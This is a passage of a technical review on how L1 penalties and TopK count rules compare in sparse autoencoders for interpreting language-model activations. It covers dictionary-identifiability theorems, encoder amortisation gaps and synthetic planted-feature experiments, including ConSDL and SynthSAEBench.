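The case for L1 at low SNR is weaker in autoencoders than in regression. Shrinkage helps in regression because fitting more of the residual means fitting noise. In an autoencoder, some of the residual is signal, so a method that fits more of it may be recovering real features. But a missing feature can cause more persistent errors than random noise does. If its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with some atom, it adds half its strength to that atom's inner product on every input where it appears, and more data will not average this out. With tied weights,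 an L1 penalty removes the false activation only if it is smaller than $\lambda$, and TopK removes it only if $k$ other atoms have larger outputs.

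## Theorems on learning the dictionary itself

The theorems so far assume a known dictionary. If the atoms must also be learned, several different dictionaries may fit the activations equally well. Even if one fits best, training may converge to another.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Recovering a dictionary means recovering its atoms up to order and sign, because swapping two atoms along with their coefficients, or flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Nonnegative codes rule out the sign flips, and unit-length atoms rule out changes of scale.

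The inputs also need varied supports. If two features always occur together, every activation they produce lies in the plane spanned by their directions, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would fit equally well. Inputs with only one of the two features active remove this ambiguity, because they lie along that feature's direction.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general uniqueness theorem. They assume that each activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most $k$ of the $m$ atoms, and that no two codes with at most $k$ atoms give the same activation. Given enough suitably varied activations, any dictionary that reproduces each of them with at most $k$ atoms must match the original up to the order and scale of its atoms.

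The proof starts with many activations that have the same support and together span a $k$-dimensional subspace. Any other dictionary that fits the data has only finitely many supports, so at least $k$ of these activations must share a support there too, and the two supports must span the same subspace. Repeating this for every support matches all the subspaces. The atoms must then match, because two subspaces whose supports share a single atom meet only along that atom's line.

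The theorem assumes activations from $k + 1$ random codes for each possible support, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ activations in total. That is 18 for four atoms used in pairs, and about $10^{129}$ for 3,072 atoms with $k = 60$. This number is sufficient but may not be the minimum, so fewer activations may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that any realistic dataset determines the dictionary.

Under this result, any method that reproduces the data exactly with at most $k$ atoms per input has found the right dictionary, whether it enforces sparsity with an L1 penalty or an exact count. A TopK autoencoder meets the count requirement automatically, but it doesn't reproduce real activations exactly.

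### L1 and local minima

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, asked whether minimising the L1 norm leads to the true atoms. Their objective is the smallest total L1 norm of any codes $Z$ that reproduce the activations $X$ exactly:

$$\min_{W}\ \min_{Z:\ WZ = X}\ \sum_{i,j} |Z_{ij}|, \qquad \text{with every atom in } W \text{ of length 1}.$$

Learning the dictionary is not a convex problem, even with L1, because the dictionary and the codes multiply each other. Reordering the atoms alone creates many equivalent minima. Gribonval and Schnass still preferred L1 to counting nonzero coefficients, because the count is unstable under noise. If the codes must reproduce noisy activations exactly, even a little noise can make almost every coefficient nonzero.

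Their theorem covers dictionaries with low coherence and as many atoms as dimensions. It assumes that each feature is active independently with probability $p$ and has a Gaussian coefficient. If the number of activations is at least a constant times $m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of atoms, the true dictionary is very likely a local minimum. For 768 atoms, $m \log m$ is about 5,100, but the constant is unknown. Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this one allows some inputs to have many active features.

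The role of sparsity and coherence is easy to derive for two atoms with cosine $\mu$. If the first atom is tilted slightly toward or away from the second, the second atom needs a small coefficient to correct the tilt when its feature is inactive, which raises the L1 norm. When the feature is active, the correction raises the second atom's coefficient as often as it lowers it, so the average change is zero. The tilt also changes the first atom's coefficient, and one of the two directions lowers that coefficient by an amount proportional to $\mu$. The increase outweighs this reduction if $\mu < 1 - p$. Gribonval and Schnass found the same rule of thumb in two-dimensional simulations, with 100 random draws for each setting.

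In 2018, Wu and Yu extended these results by giving a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum. They showed that it can be one with up to about $1/\mu^2$ active atoms on average, ignoring constants. In 2020, Wang, Wu and Yu allowed nonnegative coefficients and gave conditions under which the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum, meaning the only one from which the loss rises at a linear rate in every direction. Both papers assume as many atoms as dimensions, whereas sparse autoencoders usually have several times more atoms than dimensions.

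### The same data under different rules

These theorems make different assumptions and prove different things, so they don't show which objective is better. Hillar and Sommer rule out every rival dictionary, even when there are more atoms than dimensions, provided the codes are exactly sparse. The L1 results allow some dense codes, but they cover only square dictionaries, and most of them concern local minima.

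A small example suggests that any general ranking would need further conditions. Suppose two perpendicular features produce three equally common activations: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The codes are nonnegative, and an ideal solver finds the best code for each dictionary. The rules then favour different dictionaries:

| Rule | Dictionary with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Both atoms tilted about 5° toward each other |
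| Small L0 penalty | The true atoms |
| At most one atom per input | One true atom, the other 32° off |
| At most two atoms per input | The true atoms, or any pair spread wider apart |

Under the L1 penalty, tilting the atoms toward each other reduces the coefficients needed for (1, 1). The extra error on the other two activations grows only with the square of the angle, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss. The tilt disappears as $\lambda$ approaches zero. It doesn't occur in Gribonval and Schnass's model because positive and negative coefficients cancel on average, which can't happen with nonnegative codes.

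A limit of one atom does more damage, because (1, 1) then needs an atom that mixes the two features. With a limit of two, atoms more than 90° apart can still reproduce all three activations with nonnegative coefficients, and nothing in the loss favours the true pair. The L0 penalty does favour it, because the wider atoms need two coefficients for some activations where the true pair needs only one. So in this example, the advantage of counting over L1 depends on letting the count vary between inputs.

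### When the codes remain ambiguous

Even a correct dictionary doesn't guarantee correct codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which any encoder that uses at most $k$ atoms has a rival with the same reconstruction error and different supports. The smallest case has four atoms in a plane:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (0, 1), \quad w_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2, 1), \quad w_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1, 2).$$

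The activation (1, 1) equals both $w_1 + w_2$ and $0.745\,(w_3 + w_4)$. As in the four-variable counterexample of Guo and colleagues, the two codes have the same number of nonzero coefficients, and an L1 penalty picks the one with the smaller norm (here the second, at 1.49 instead of 2), whether or not it is the true one. But here both codes are nonnegative, so requiring nonnegative coefficients doesn't rule out either one.

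The theorem shows only that a bad dictionary exists, which is weaker than Nelson and colleagues' claim that different training runs are "likely" to produce different dictionaries and codes. In their construction, all the atoms lie in a single $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 40$ and 768-dimensional activations, such a dictionary could reconstruct only activations in that 40-dimensional subspace. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the more general point that exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary together don't guarantee the right latents.

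### Approximate restricted isometry

The usual way to rule out such ambiguity is the restricted isometry property. It requires every sparse code $z$ to have nearly the same length as its reconstruction:

$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Wz\|_2^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|z\|_2^2.$$

For two atoms, $\delta$ is the absolute cosine between them. For larger sets, it measures how far the atoms are from being mutually perpendicular. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues impose the condition only on sets that matter for the data. In their approximate version, it must hold for the combined supports of any two inputs that occur. This covers every pair of atoms that the data uses, so two atoms can be nearly identical only if at least one of them is never used.

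Their main theorem compares two autoencoders trained on the same distribution. If both satisfy the following assumptions, their atoms and codes must nearly match, apart from order and sign:

| Assumption | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approximate restricted isometry | The condition above holds with some $\delta < 1$ for the combined supports of any two observed inputs |
| Rich supports | For each atom, two observed supports share that atom and no other; for each pair of atoms, two disjoint supports contain one each |
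| Low error | The reconstruction error stays below a strict limit on every input |
| Diverse codes | Among inputs with the same support, the coefficients vary in all $k$ directions and fill some region of positive volume |
| Bounded data | Activations have a maximum length |
| Least-squares coefficients | Each code is the best fit on its own support |

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's but allows for error. Restricted isometry keeps the subspaces of different supports apart. Low error and diverse codes then force each subspace in one autoencoder to lie close to a subspace in the other. Because the supports are rich, the proof can isolate each atom by comparing subspaces that share only that atom.

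Nelson and colleagues originally made a weaker diversity assumption. They found a gap in the proof while using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The original assumption required one varied batch of inputs with the same support in the first autoencoder. Those inputs could have different supports in the second, and then they wouldn't identify a matching subspace. The stronger assumption guarantees a varied batch that shares a support in both autoencoders.

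Real autoencoders come nowhere near the error limit. With $\alpha = \sqrt{1 - (2\delta/(1+\delta))^2}$, the length of the error must be at most

$$\frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha + 2)},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. Two supports of 40 atoms contain up to 80 atoms between them, and for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions $\delta$ is already about 0.75. The limit is then about $0.001\,\zeta$. Since $\zeta$ can't exceed the length of a code, this is at most about 0.2% of the length of an activation, and probably far less. Nelson and colleagues' TopK autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1. That corresponds to an error length of about 0.4, roughly 200 times the most generous limit.

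The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of what helps than as a guarantee for existing autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues compute a quantity it suggests, the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of $W_S^\top W_S$, where $W_S$ contains the $2k$ atoms with the largest encoder outputs for an input. This is about 0.10 for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, but 0.183 for their TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, so atoms with the largest outputs for the same input overlap more than random ones do. The same quantity can also be added to the training loss as a penalty.

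The sparsity rule matters here because the theorem makes assumptions about the codes. Without refitting, neither L1's shrunken coefficients nor TopK's one-pass coefficients generally meet the least-squares assumption. Nonnegative codes are a problem under both rules because the dictionary may need two nearly opposite atoms to represent one direction. If both atoms appear in the combined supports, $\delta$ is close to 1. Nelson and colleagues avoid this by allowing negative coefficients and keeping the $k$ largest in absolute value.

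### Why one linear pass is not enough

The low-error assumption also requires an encoder that can find good codes. A shared encoder's codes can be worse than the best codes an optimiser could find for each input separately, and this difference is called the amortisation gap.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a ReLU encoder can't close this gap for every sparse code. They first consider features active one at a time, then in pairs. When only feature 1 is active, latent 1 must output that feature's exact strength, and every other latent must receive zero or a negative value. The same holds for feature 2 and latent 2. When both features are active, the linear map adds the two sets of values, so latent 1 receives the strength of feature 1 plus a contribution from feature 2 that can't be positive. The total must still equal the strength of feature 1, so that contribution must be zero. The same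 argument for every pair shows that no feature can affect another feature's latent. This requires $m$ independent outputs, but a linear map from $d$ numbers has at most $d$.

This argument does not depend on the training loss, so an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty and no penalty all leave the same gap if the encoder has the same form. O'Neill and colleagues left TopK for future work, but a similar argument covers its coefficients. TopK does not change the values it keeps, so a kept value is right for every combination of feature strengths only if no other active feature contributes to it. If every pair of features can occur together, this again requires $m$ independent outputs.

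Finding the right support is an easier task, and here the architecture does matter. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) considered features that are either on or off, with Gaussian noise. They proved that if a feature's atom partly overlaps another, no function of a single linear projection can give the exact probability that the feature is on.

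The reason is an effect called explaining away. Wet grass may be due to rain or a sprinkler, but a wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely. How much the roof matters depends on how wet the grass is, so a fixed weighted sum of the two can't capture this effect. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, gated encoders with shared weights, and BatchTopK once it uses a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, where each latent's activity depends on the outputs of all the others. TopK could therefore do better, but ranking outputs is not the same as explaining away, and the proof doesn't show that TopK gets closer to the right answer.

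Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute several practical failures to the shared encoder. These include dead latents, dense latents (active on too many inputs), feature splitting (several latents divide one feature between them) and feature absorption (a latent for a general feature stays off when a more specific latent is on). They find that stronger sparsity usually makes several of these problems worse, and that relying less on the shared encoder reduces them. They also propose a compromise that groups similar latents to limit the computation needed to optimise each input.

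However, the encoder can't fully explain absorption. Suppose a general feature has direction (1, 0) and a specific feature, with direction (0, 1), occurs only alongside it, so the two together produce (1, 1). A dictionary with atoms along (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one atom per input, while the true dictionary needs two when both features are present. Both a count penalty and an L1 penalty are therefore lower for the absorbing dictionary, even with a perfect solver. This example also violates the rich-supports assumption, because the specific feature never appears without the general one.

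### What reconstruction can hide

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders with tied weights, no biases and no L1 term in the loss. They proved that when features overlap in certain regular patterns, such as opposite pairs, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. Even with the true directions, the autoencoder can get the features' strengths wrong. In one example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. The activation contains only their difference, so the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, and L1 does not cause it here.

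The autoencoder isn't really at fault either, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as 1.0 and 0.8. No method could tell the two pairs apart, and any sparsity rule would select 0.2 and 0.

Their second example separates lost information from encoder error. Three features point 120 degrees apart and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from each leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparsest nonnegative code is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A solver could find this code, but the one-pass encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The loss of 0.3 from every feature is unavoidable, but the remaining error is an amortisation gap.

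Cui and colleagues also proved that recovery becomes exact, and the solution unique, as the features become so rare that almost no input has more than one active. This is a much stricter requirement than ordinary sparsity. The theorem further assumes that no two features have a positive cosine similarity. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, so a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 such features, fewer than most autoencoders try to find.

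As a remedy, Cui and colleagues multiply the reconstruction error in each coordinate by a weight, with smaller weights for coordinates that mix more features. They do this because errors in the code can cancel in the reconstruction. In the example with opposite features, the activation is reconstructed perfectly even though the code has a squared error of 1.28. They report that reweighting made latents more interpretable in their experiments. The method depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the activation space would change which ones look mixed. It changes only the reconstruction term, so it works with either sparsity rule, but it can't restore feature strengths that cancelled before the activation reached the autoencoder.

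## Experiments with planted features at matched sparsity

The theorems describe ideal solutions, and a trained autoencoder may end up far from them. Experiments with planted features test the outcome of training itself, because researchers can compare the learned atoms with the true ones. Four recent studies used them to compare exact counts with L1 penalties or with hybrids of L1, and their results conflict:

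| Study | Dimensions | Planted features | Latents | Active features per input | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bal | 8 | 22 | 128 | 1.1 on average | TopK recovers more features than L1 at the sparsest setting |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | Same as features | 60 on average | L1 does better when features are about equally common, TopK when they are not |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 16 | TopK loses far more latents than an L1 hybrid |
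| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 34 on average | Count-based designs lead, except when feature strengths vary widely |

The sparsity rule explains only part of this conflict. The experiments also differ in how often each feature occurs, how similar the atoms are, how the encoder computes its codes, and how the researchers trained and tuned their models.

### Sparsity level in a small test

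Bal first trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1, and the training loss gave some features more weight than others. The network dropped the 10 features with the least weight and represented the other 22. Bal then trained autoencoders on the network's activations, using three random seeds for each setting. A feature counted as recovered if at least one atom had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it.

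| Autoencoder | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, $k = 6$ | 6.00 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 7.90 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| TopK, $k = 13$ | 12.92 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
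| L1, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 14.68 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

At an L0 near 4, TopK recovered every feature with every seed, while L1 recovered 77%. This sparsest comparison is the only one in which the recovery scores favour TopK. At an L0 of 6, interpolating between the L1 settings gives a recovery score of about 0.54, the same as TopK's, and L1 matches or slightly beats TopK in the denser codes. Bal concludes that TopK is better at every sparsity level tested, which is true for reconstruction but not for recovery.

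The L0 values don't quite match even at the sparsest setting. Recovery changes so quickly there that interpolating between the two sparsest TopK settings gives a recovery of only 0.90 at an L0 of 4.42. The mismatch may therefore account for nearly half of the gap between 1.00 and 0.77.

Accidental matches are also common in eight dimensions. A random direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature about once in 1,100 tries. With 128 random atoms, each feature would have about an 11% chance of a match, the same figure as the TopK autoencoder's score with $k = 13$. In 768 dimensions, an accidental match would practically never happen.

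The scores also depend on details of training. When Bal retrained the two TopK autoencoders with numerical settings that made the results repeatable, the one with $k = 4$ again recovered all 22 features, but the one with $k = 13$ recovered 18 (82%), up from an average of 11% in the original runs. Bal did not repeat the L1 runs. In the new $k = 4$ autoencoder, the features in each of two opposite pairs shared an atom, so the 22 recovered features corresponded to only 20 atoms.

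The test is useful for studying how an autoencoder can fail, but it is weak evidence about which rule works better at scale. It covers one small network, and the L1 result at the decisive setting has a standard deviation of 0.11 over three seeds.

### Measuring shrinkage by refitting

Bal also tested whether shrinkage explains L1's worse reconstruction. For each of 5,000 new activations, Bal kept the autoencoder's atoms and its choice of active latents fixed and adjusted only the sizes of the coefficients to minimise the reconstruction error. This changes nothing if the coefficients are already the best for the chosen atoms.

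For the L1 autoencoder, refitting removed 91.2% of the error and raised the active coefficients by 22.5% on average. For TopK, it removed 64.8% of the error but changed the average coefficient by only −0.05%. Both encoders estimated coefficients badly, but L1 mostly underestimated them, as expected from shrinkage, while TopK's errors cancelled on average, as one would expect from an encoder that estimates every coefficient in a single pass.

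If the same percentages apply to the average losses in the table, the remaining error would be about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. L1 would then reconstruct better than TopK after refitting, although it uses slightly more latents. This suggests that L1's choice of latents was at least as good for reconstruction as TopK's.

The test can't show whether shrinkage caused L1 to miss features, because it keeps the atoms fixed. Shrinkage could have affected the atoms during training, when other atoms can learn to fit what shrinkage leaves in the residual. Testing this would require refitting the coefficients during training as well as afterwards.

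### Dictionary size and uneven frequencies

Choi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They drew random, nearly perpendicular atoms in 768 dimensions, gave each active feature a positive coefficient of about 1, typically varying by 25%, and added no noise. For each setting, they generated a million activations and trained every autoencoder for five passes over them, with three seeds.

The experiments varied the number of features and how unevenly they occurred. The $r$-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, capped at 1. At $\beta = 0$, all features are equally common. At $\beta = 1$, with 3,072 features, the six most common are active on every input, and the rarest is active on about one input in 440.

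This table gives the average cosine between learned atoms and planted ones after one-to-one matching, first for L1 and then for TopK:

| Frequencies | 3,072 features | 6,144 features | 9,216 features | 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\beta = 0$) | 0.983 / 0.982 | 0.970 / 0.810 | 0.777 / 0.227 | 0.367 / 0.181 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.967 / 0.943 | 0.899 / 0.803 | 0.509 / 0.463 | 0.437 / 0.297 |
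| $\beta = 0.7$ | 0.702 / 0.886 | 0.369 / 0.695 | 0.359 / 0.512 | 0.270 / 0.354 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.334 / 0.755 | 0.163 / 0.551 | 0.181 / 0.445 | 0.167 / 0.356 |

L1 is ahead in all eight settings with $\beta$ of 0 or 0.5, although the first is practically a tie. TopK is ahead in all eight with $\beta$ of 0.7 or 1. The scores hardly vary between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. Testing only one row of this table could favor either method, depending on the row.

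Both rules do worse as the dictionary grows. With equal frequencies, neither autoencoder had any dead latents, so dead latents don't explain the decline. The difficulty of ranking atoms in one pass explains only a little of it. If a TopK encoder used the transpose of the true dictionary and all active features were equally strong, about 49 of its 60 choices would be right with 3,072 atoms and about 44 with 12,288, but the learned dictionary's score fell from 0.982 to 0.181. Most of the decline must therefore arise while the autoencoder is learning its atoms.

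A larger dictionary also leaves fewer examples of each feature. If all features are equally frequent, each one occurs in about 19,500 of the million activations when there are 3,072 features, and in about 4,900 when there are 12,288. Those 4,900 examples are still enough to learn from, because a different method recovered almost the whole dictionary from the same amount of data.

Letting the count vary between inputs didn't help either. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK scored 0.98, 0.76, 0.22 and 0.17 across the four sizes, about the same as TopK or slightly worse. This was despite the number of active features varying in this data, which should suit BatchTopK better than TopK, since TopK fixes the count for every input.

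The results for very uneven frequencies need more caution. At $\beta = 1$, the L1 autoencoders' explained variance was between −0.07 and −0.38 across all dictionary sizes, while an autoencoder that always returned the average activation would score 0. If an autoencoder with a well-adjusted bias scores below 0, scaling down all its coefficients would reduce both its reconstruction error and its L1 penalty. The L1 autoencoders therefore had not reached even a local minimum of their loss, so this row compares TopK with L1 autoencoders that had not finished training.

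That explanation doesn't cover $\beta = 0.7$, where L1's explained variance was positive but TopK still did better. Uneven frequencies may therefore be a real problem for L1, but these experiments don't isolate the reason.

### Solving for each code during training

The method that recovered nearly the whole dictionary is Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues designed. It has no encoder. Each training step works as follows:

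1. **Select atoms.** For every activation in the batch, ConSDL solves the lasso with nonnegative coefficients, using the current dictionary. The solver starts from zero and repeats a simple update, which reduces the reconstruction error and then soft-thresholds the coefficients. It ran 50 iterations in the synthetic experiments.
2. **Refit.** It keeps the selected atoms and re-estimates their coefficients without the L1 penalty, still requiring them to be nonnegative. This takes 5 to 30 further iterations and can't add new atoms.
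3. **Find similar pairs.** For each active atom, it looks for the most similar atom that is also active on the same input. It penalises the pair if their cosine exceeds a set margin, and the penalty rises steeply as the cosine approaches 1.
4. **Update the dictionary.** It holds the codes fixed and changes the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error plus the similarity penalty. It then rescales every atom to length 1.

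Across all 16 settings, the learned atoms matched the planted ones with an average cosine between 0.92 and 1.00. The correlation between learned and true coefficients was between 0.90 and 1.00. With 12,288 equally common features, ConSDL's atoms scored 0.98, compared with 0.367 for the L1 autoencoder's and 0.181 for TopK's.

ConSDL chooses its atoms with an L1 penalty, so L1 selection is compatible with almost complete recovery of the dictionary in this kind of data. The ordinary L1 autoencoder's failures must therefore come largely from its one-pass encoder, its shrinkage during training or its tendency to learn redundant atoms, all of which ConSDL changes.

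The lasso theory also fits the results with equal frequencies. Counting only positive errors adapts the false-discovery formula of Su and colleagues to nonnegative coefficients. At full power and without noise, the adapted formula gives a minimum of about 1 wrong atom per input for 3,072 features and about 4 for 12,288. ConSDL's codes averaged 61 and 63 active atoms, respectively, when each input had 60 true features.

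When feature frequencies are very uneven, ConSDL recovers the dictionary much better than the supports. At $\beta = 1$, capping the probabilities at 1 leaves about 50 active features on an average input, but ConSDL used 103 to 128 atoms, so on average at least half of its active atoms must have been wrong. The coefficients still correlated well with the true ones, presumably because most of the wrong atoms received small values. A cut-off might therefore remove many of them.

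Steps 1 and 2 are close to the relaxed lasso with $\phi = 0$, although ConSDL stops after a limited number of iterations, so some shrinkage may remain. Refitting can't correct the lasso's choice of variables in ordinary regression, but it can improve selection indirectly in ConSDL. The refitted coefficients determine the next dictionary update, which changes the atoms the lasso selects afterwards.

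Solving for each code probably isn't enough, since the simpler method of Barin-Pacela and colleagues did worse with larger dictionaries. Choi and colleagues tried to include that method in their comparison but couldn't get stable results. They tested the components of their own method separately on real activations, so we can't tell from the synthetic results how much refitting and the similarity penalty each contributed.

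The similarity penalty may also work better on planted atoms than on real features. The planted atoms were random and therefore nearly perpendicular, so pushing active atoms apart moved the learned dictionary toward the planted one. If two real features had similar directions and often occurred together, the same penalty could push their atoms away from the correct directions.

ConSDL is also slower to train. On activations with 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 3,072 atoms, it took 3.00 microseconds per activation, compared with 0.36 for TopK and 0.32 for L1.

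### Better solvers can fit interference

Matching pursuit also computes a separate solution for each input, choosing one atom at a time from what remains of the activation. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, it scored 0.99 with equal frequencies and up to 6,144 features, but only 0.17 with 9,216 features. When $\beta$ was 0.7 or 1, it scored only 0.18 to 0.25 at every dictionary size.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a reason this kind of solver can go wrong. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, uses more realistic data than the other studies do. Some features occur much more often than others, and some tend to occur together. Most also belong to a hierarchy in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a more general one, such as "dog", is active too. The autoencoders have a quarter as many latents as the data has features, because researchers expect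 language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

They trained five seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45. For L1 and JumpReLU, an automatic controller adjusted the penalty during training to reach the chosen L0, so the sparsity levels match better than in the other studies. They scored the atoms by average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, and the latents by F1, which combines precision and recall.

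JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically at L0 values of 20 and 25. A variant of BatchTopK called a Matryoshka autoencoder did best on both atoms and latents. It must reconstruct each activation several times, first using only the first part of its dictionary and then using larger and larger parts, which favors placing general features first. Its highest F1 was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the most common features, so the activations contained information that none of the autoencoders fully captured.

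Matching pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on both atoms and latents. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Greater overlap lowered the explained variance of every other design but raised that of matching pursuit, even as its atoms and latents became less accurate.

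The likely reason is that matching pursuit can use accidental overlaps to fit the residual, the part of an activation not yet reconstructed. When many atoms share few dimensions, some atom always points roughly toward the residual, so choosing it improves the reconstruction even if its feature is absent. In a rough calculation with 4,096 random atoms, 25 steps would remove more than half of a random residual in 256 dimensions, but less than a fifth in 1,536.

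Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may explain why simple encoders are so hard to beat. The ConSDL results show that a per-input solver can recover planted features, but only on easier data, where the features are independent and each has its own latent. The two studies don't show how ConSDL would perform on SynthSAEBench.

In one variation of the benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more from input to input. Every design learned more accurate atoms, and L1's were the most accurate. But F1 scores fell, because weak activations became harder to distinguish from interference. In the standard benchmark, a feature's strength typically varies by about 13% of its average, roughly half as much as in Choi and colleagues' data. The greater variation in Choi and colleagues' data may be one reason L1 did relatively well in their experiments with equal frequencies.

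*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also found that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while recovering few of the true features. In its synthetic test, three of the four architectures explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features.

### Similar atoms and dead latents

Most of these experiments use random atoms, which overlap little in a high-dimensional space, so they provide little evidence about dictionaries with many similar atoms. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this case directly with their adaptive elastic net autoencoder, which combines a weighted L1 penalty with a small squared L2 penalty.

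The weights depend on how active each latent has been. The autoencoder keeps a running average $\bar{h}_i$ of each latent's coefficient over all inputs, including those where the coefficient is zero. It also averages $\bar{h}_i$ over the most active latents to get a reference value $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$. The weight of latent $i$ is then

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i + \epsilon}\right)^{\gamma},$$

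where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method also limits the weights to a fixed range. In their experiments on language models, $\gamma$ was 0.5 and the range was 0.01 to 10, so a latent with a quarter of the reference activity had a weight of 2. All weights start at 1 and change gradually after a warm-up period, because a latent that happened to be inactive early on would otherwise receive a large penalty and never recover.

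Ordinary adaptive lasso weights reflect how strongly a variable contributes to one particular regression, but here a latent can receive a large weight simply because its feature is rare. If two features are equally strong but one occurs a hundred times less often, the rarer feature's latent gets a weight ten times larger, unless the limits prevent this. The method could therefore suppress rare but real features in data as uneven as the $\beta = 1$ setting.

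The squared penalty probably does more to keep similar latents alive. Suppose two identical latents must together supply a coefficient of 1. The sum of squares is 1 if one latent supplies all of it, but 0.5 if they share it equally. The L1 penalty is the same either way. The squared penalty therefore encourages similar latents to stay active together, although they may not represent different features.

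Chaudhry and colleagues give a different explanation in part of their paper, writing that the method penalises highly active latents more strongly. But their formula gives those latents the smallest weights.

Each planted atom was a weighted sum of a random direction and a direction $v$ shared by all atoms, rescaled to length 1. The random direction had weight $\sqrt{1 - \rho}$ and the shared one had weight $\sqrt{\rho}$.

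When $\rho$ is 0, the atoms are nearly perpendicular, and all the methods explained about the same amount of variance. When $\rho$ is 0.9, any two atoms have a cosine of about 0.9, and the methods differed greatly:

| L0 | Autoencoder | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 | TopK | 97.7% | 0.470 |
| About 16 | Adaptive elastic net | 40.9% | 0.507 |
| About 32 | TopK | 96.5% | 0.547 |
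| About 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 41.0% | 0.665 |

At an L0 of 16, TopK had only about 24 live latents for 1,024 features, so it can't have recovered most of them. But these TopK autoencoders lacked the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents, which put them at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues used one, and even in their worst setting, with $\beta = 1$ and 12,288 features, only 14% of TopK's latents were dead. Their atoms were much less similar, though, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much an auxiliary loss would have helped here.

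The comparison also doesn't measure whether the live latents match the planted features. Dead latents and explained variance are indirect measures, and the usual cosine score would be almost meaningless in this data. An atom pointing exactly along the shared direction $v$ would have a cosine of about 0.95 with every planted atom, so by Bal's threshold of 0.90 it would count as recovering all 1,024 features. A useful score would have to remove the shared direction first.

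The results also provide little evidence about the plain L1 penalty, because the method that performed best is a hybrid. Chaudhry and colleagues report that other penalised methods also had trouble with the similar atoms and became very sensitive to their settings. The adaptive lasso without the squared penalty often collapsed. Similar atoms therefore cause problems for both kinds of sparsity rule, although the problems differ.

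### Tuning and training length

Matching L0 exactly is difficult with an L1 penalty, because L0 results from training and can't be set directly. Choi and colleagues tried $k$ values of 60, 90 and 120 for TopK and reported the best one for each type of data. For L1, they chose the penalty to reach a comparable sparsity, and the resulting L0 ranged from about 56 to 126. TopK and L1 were therefore tuned differently.

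This mismatch can't explain the reversal between equal and uneven frequencies, because it also appears where the L0 values are close:

| Setting | L0: L1 / TopK | Match to planted atoms: L1 / TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 9,216 features, $\beta = 0$ | 62.5 / 60 | 0.777 / 0.227 |
| 6,144 features, $\beta = 1$ | 56.5 / 60 | 0.163 / 0.551 |

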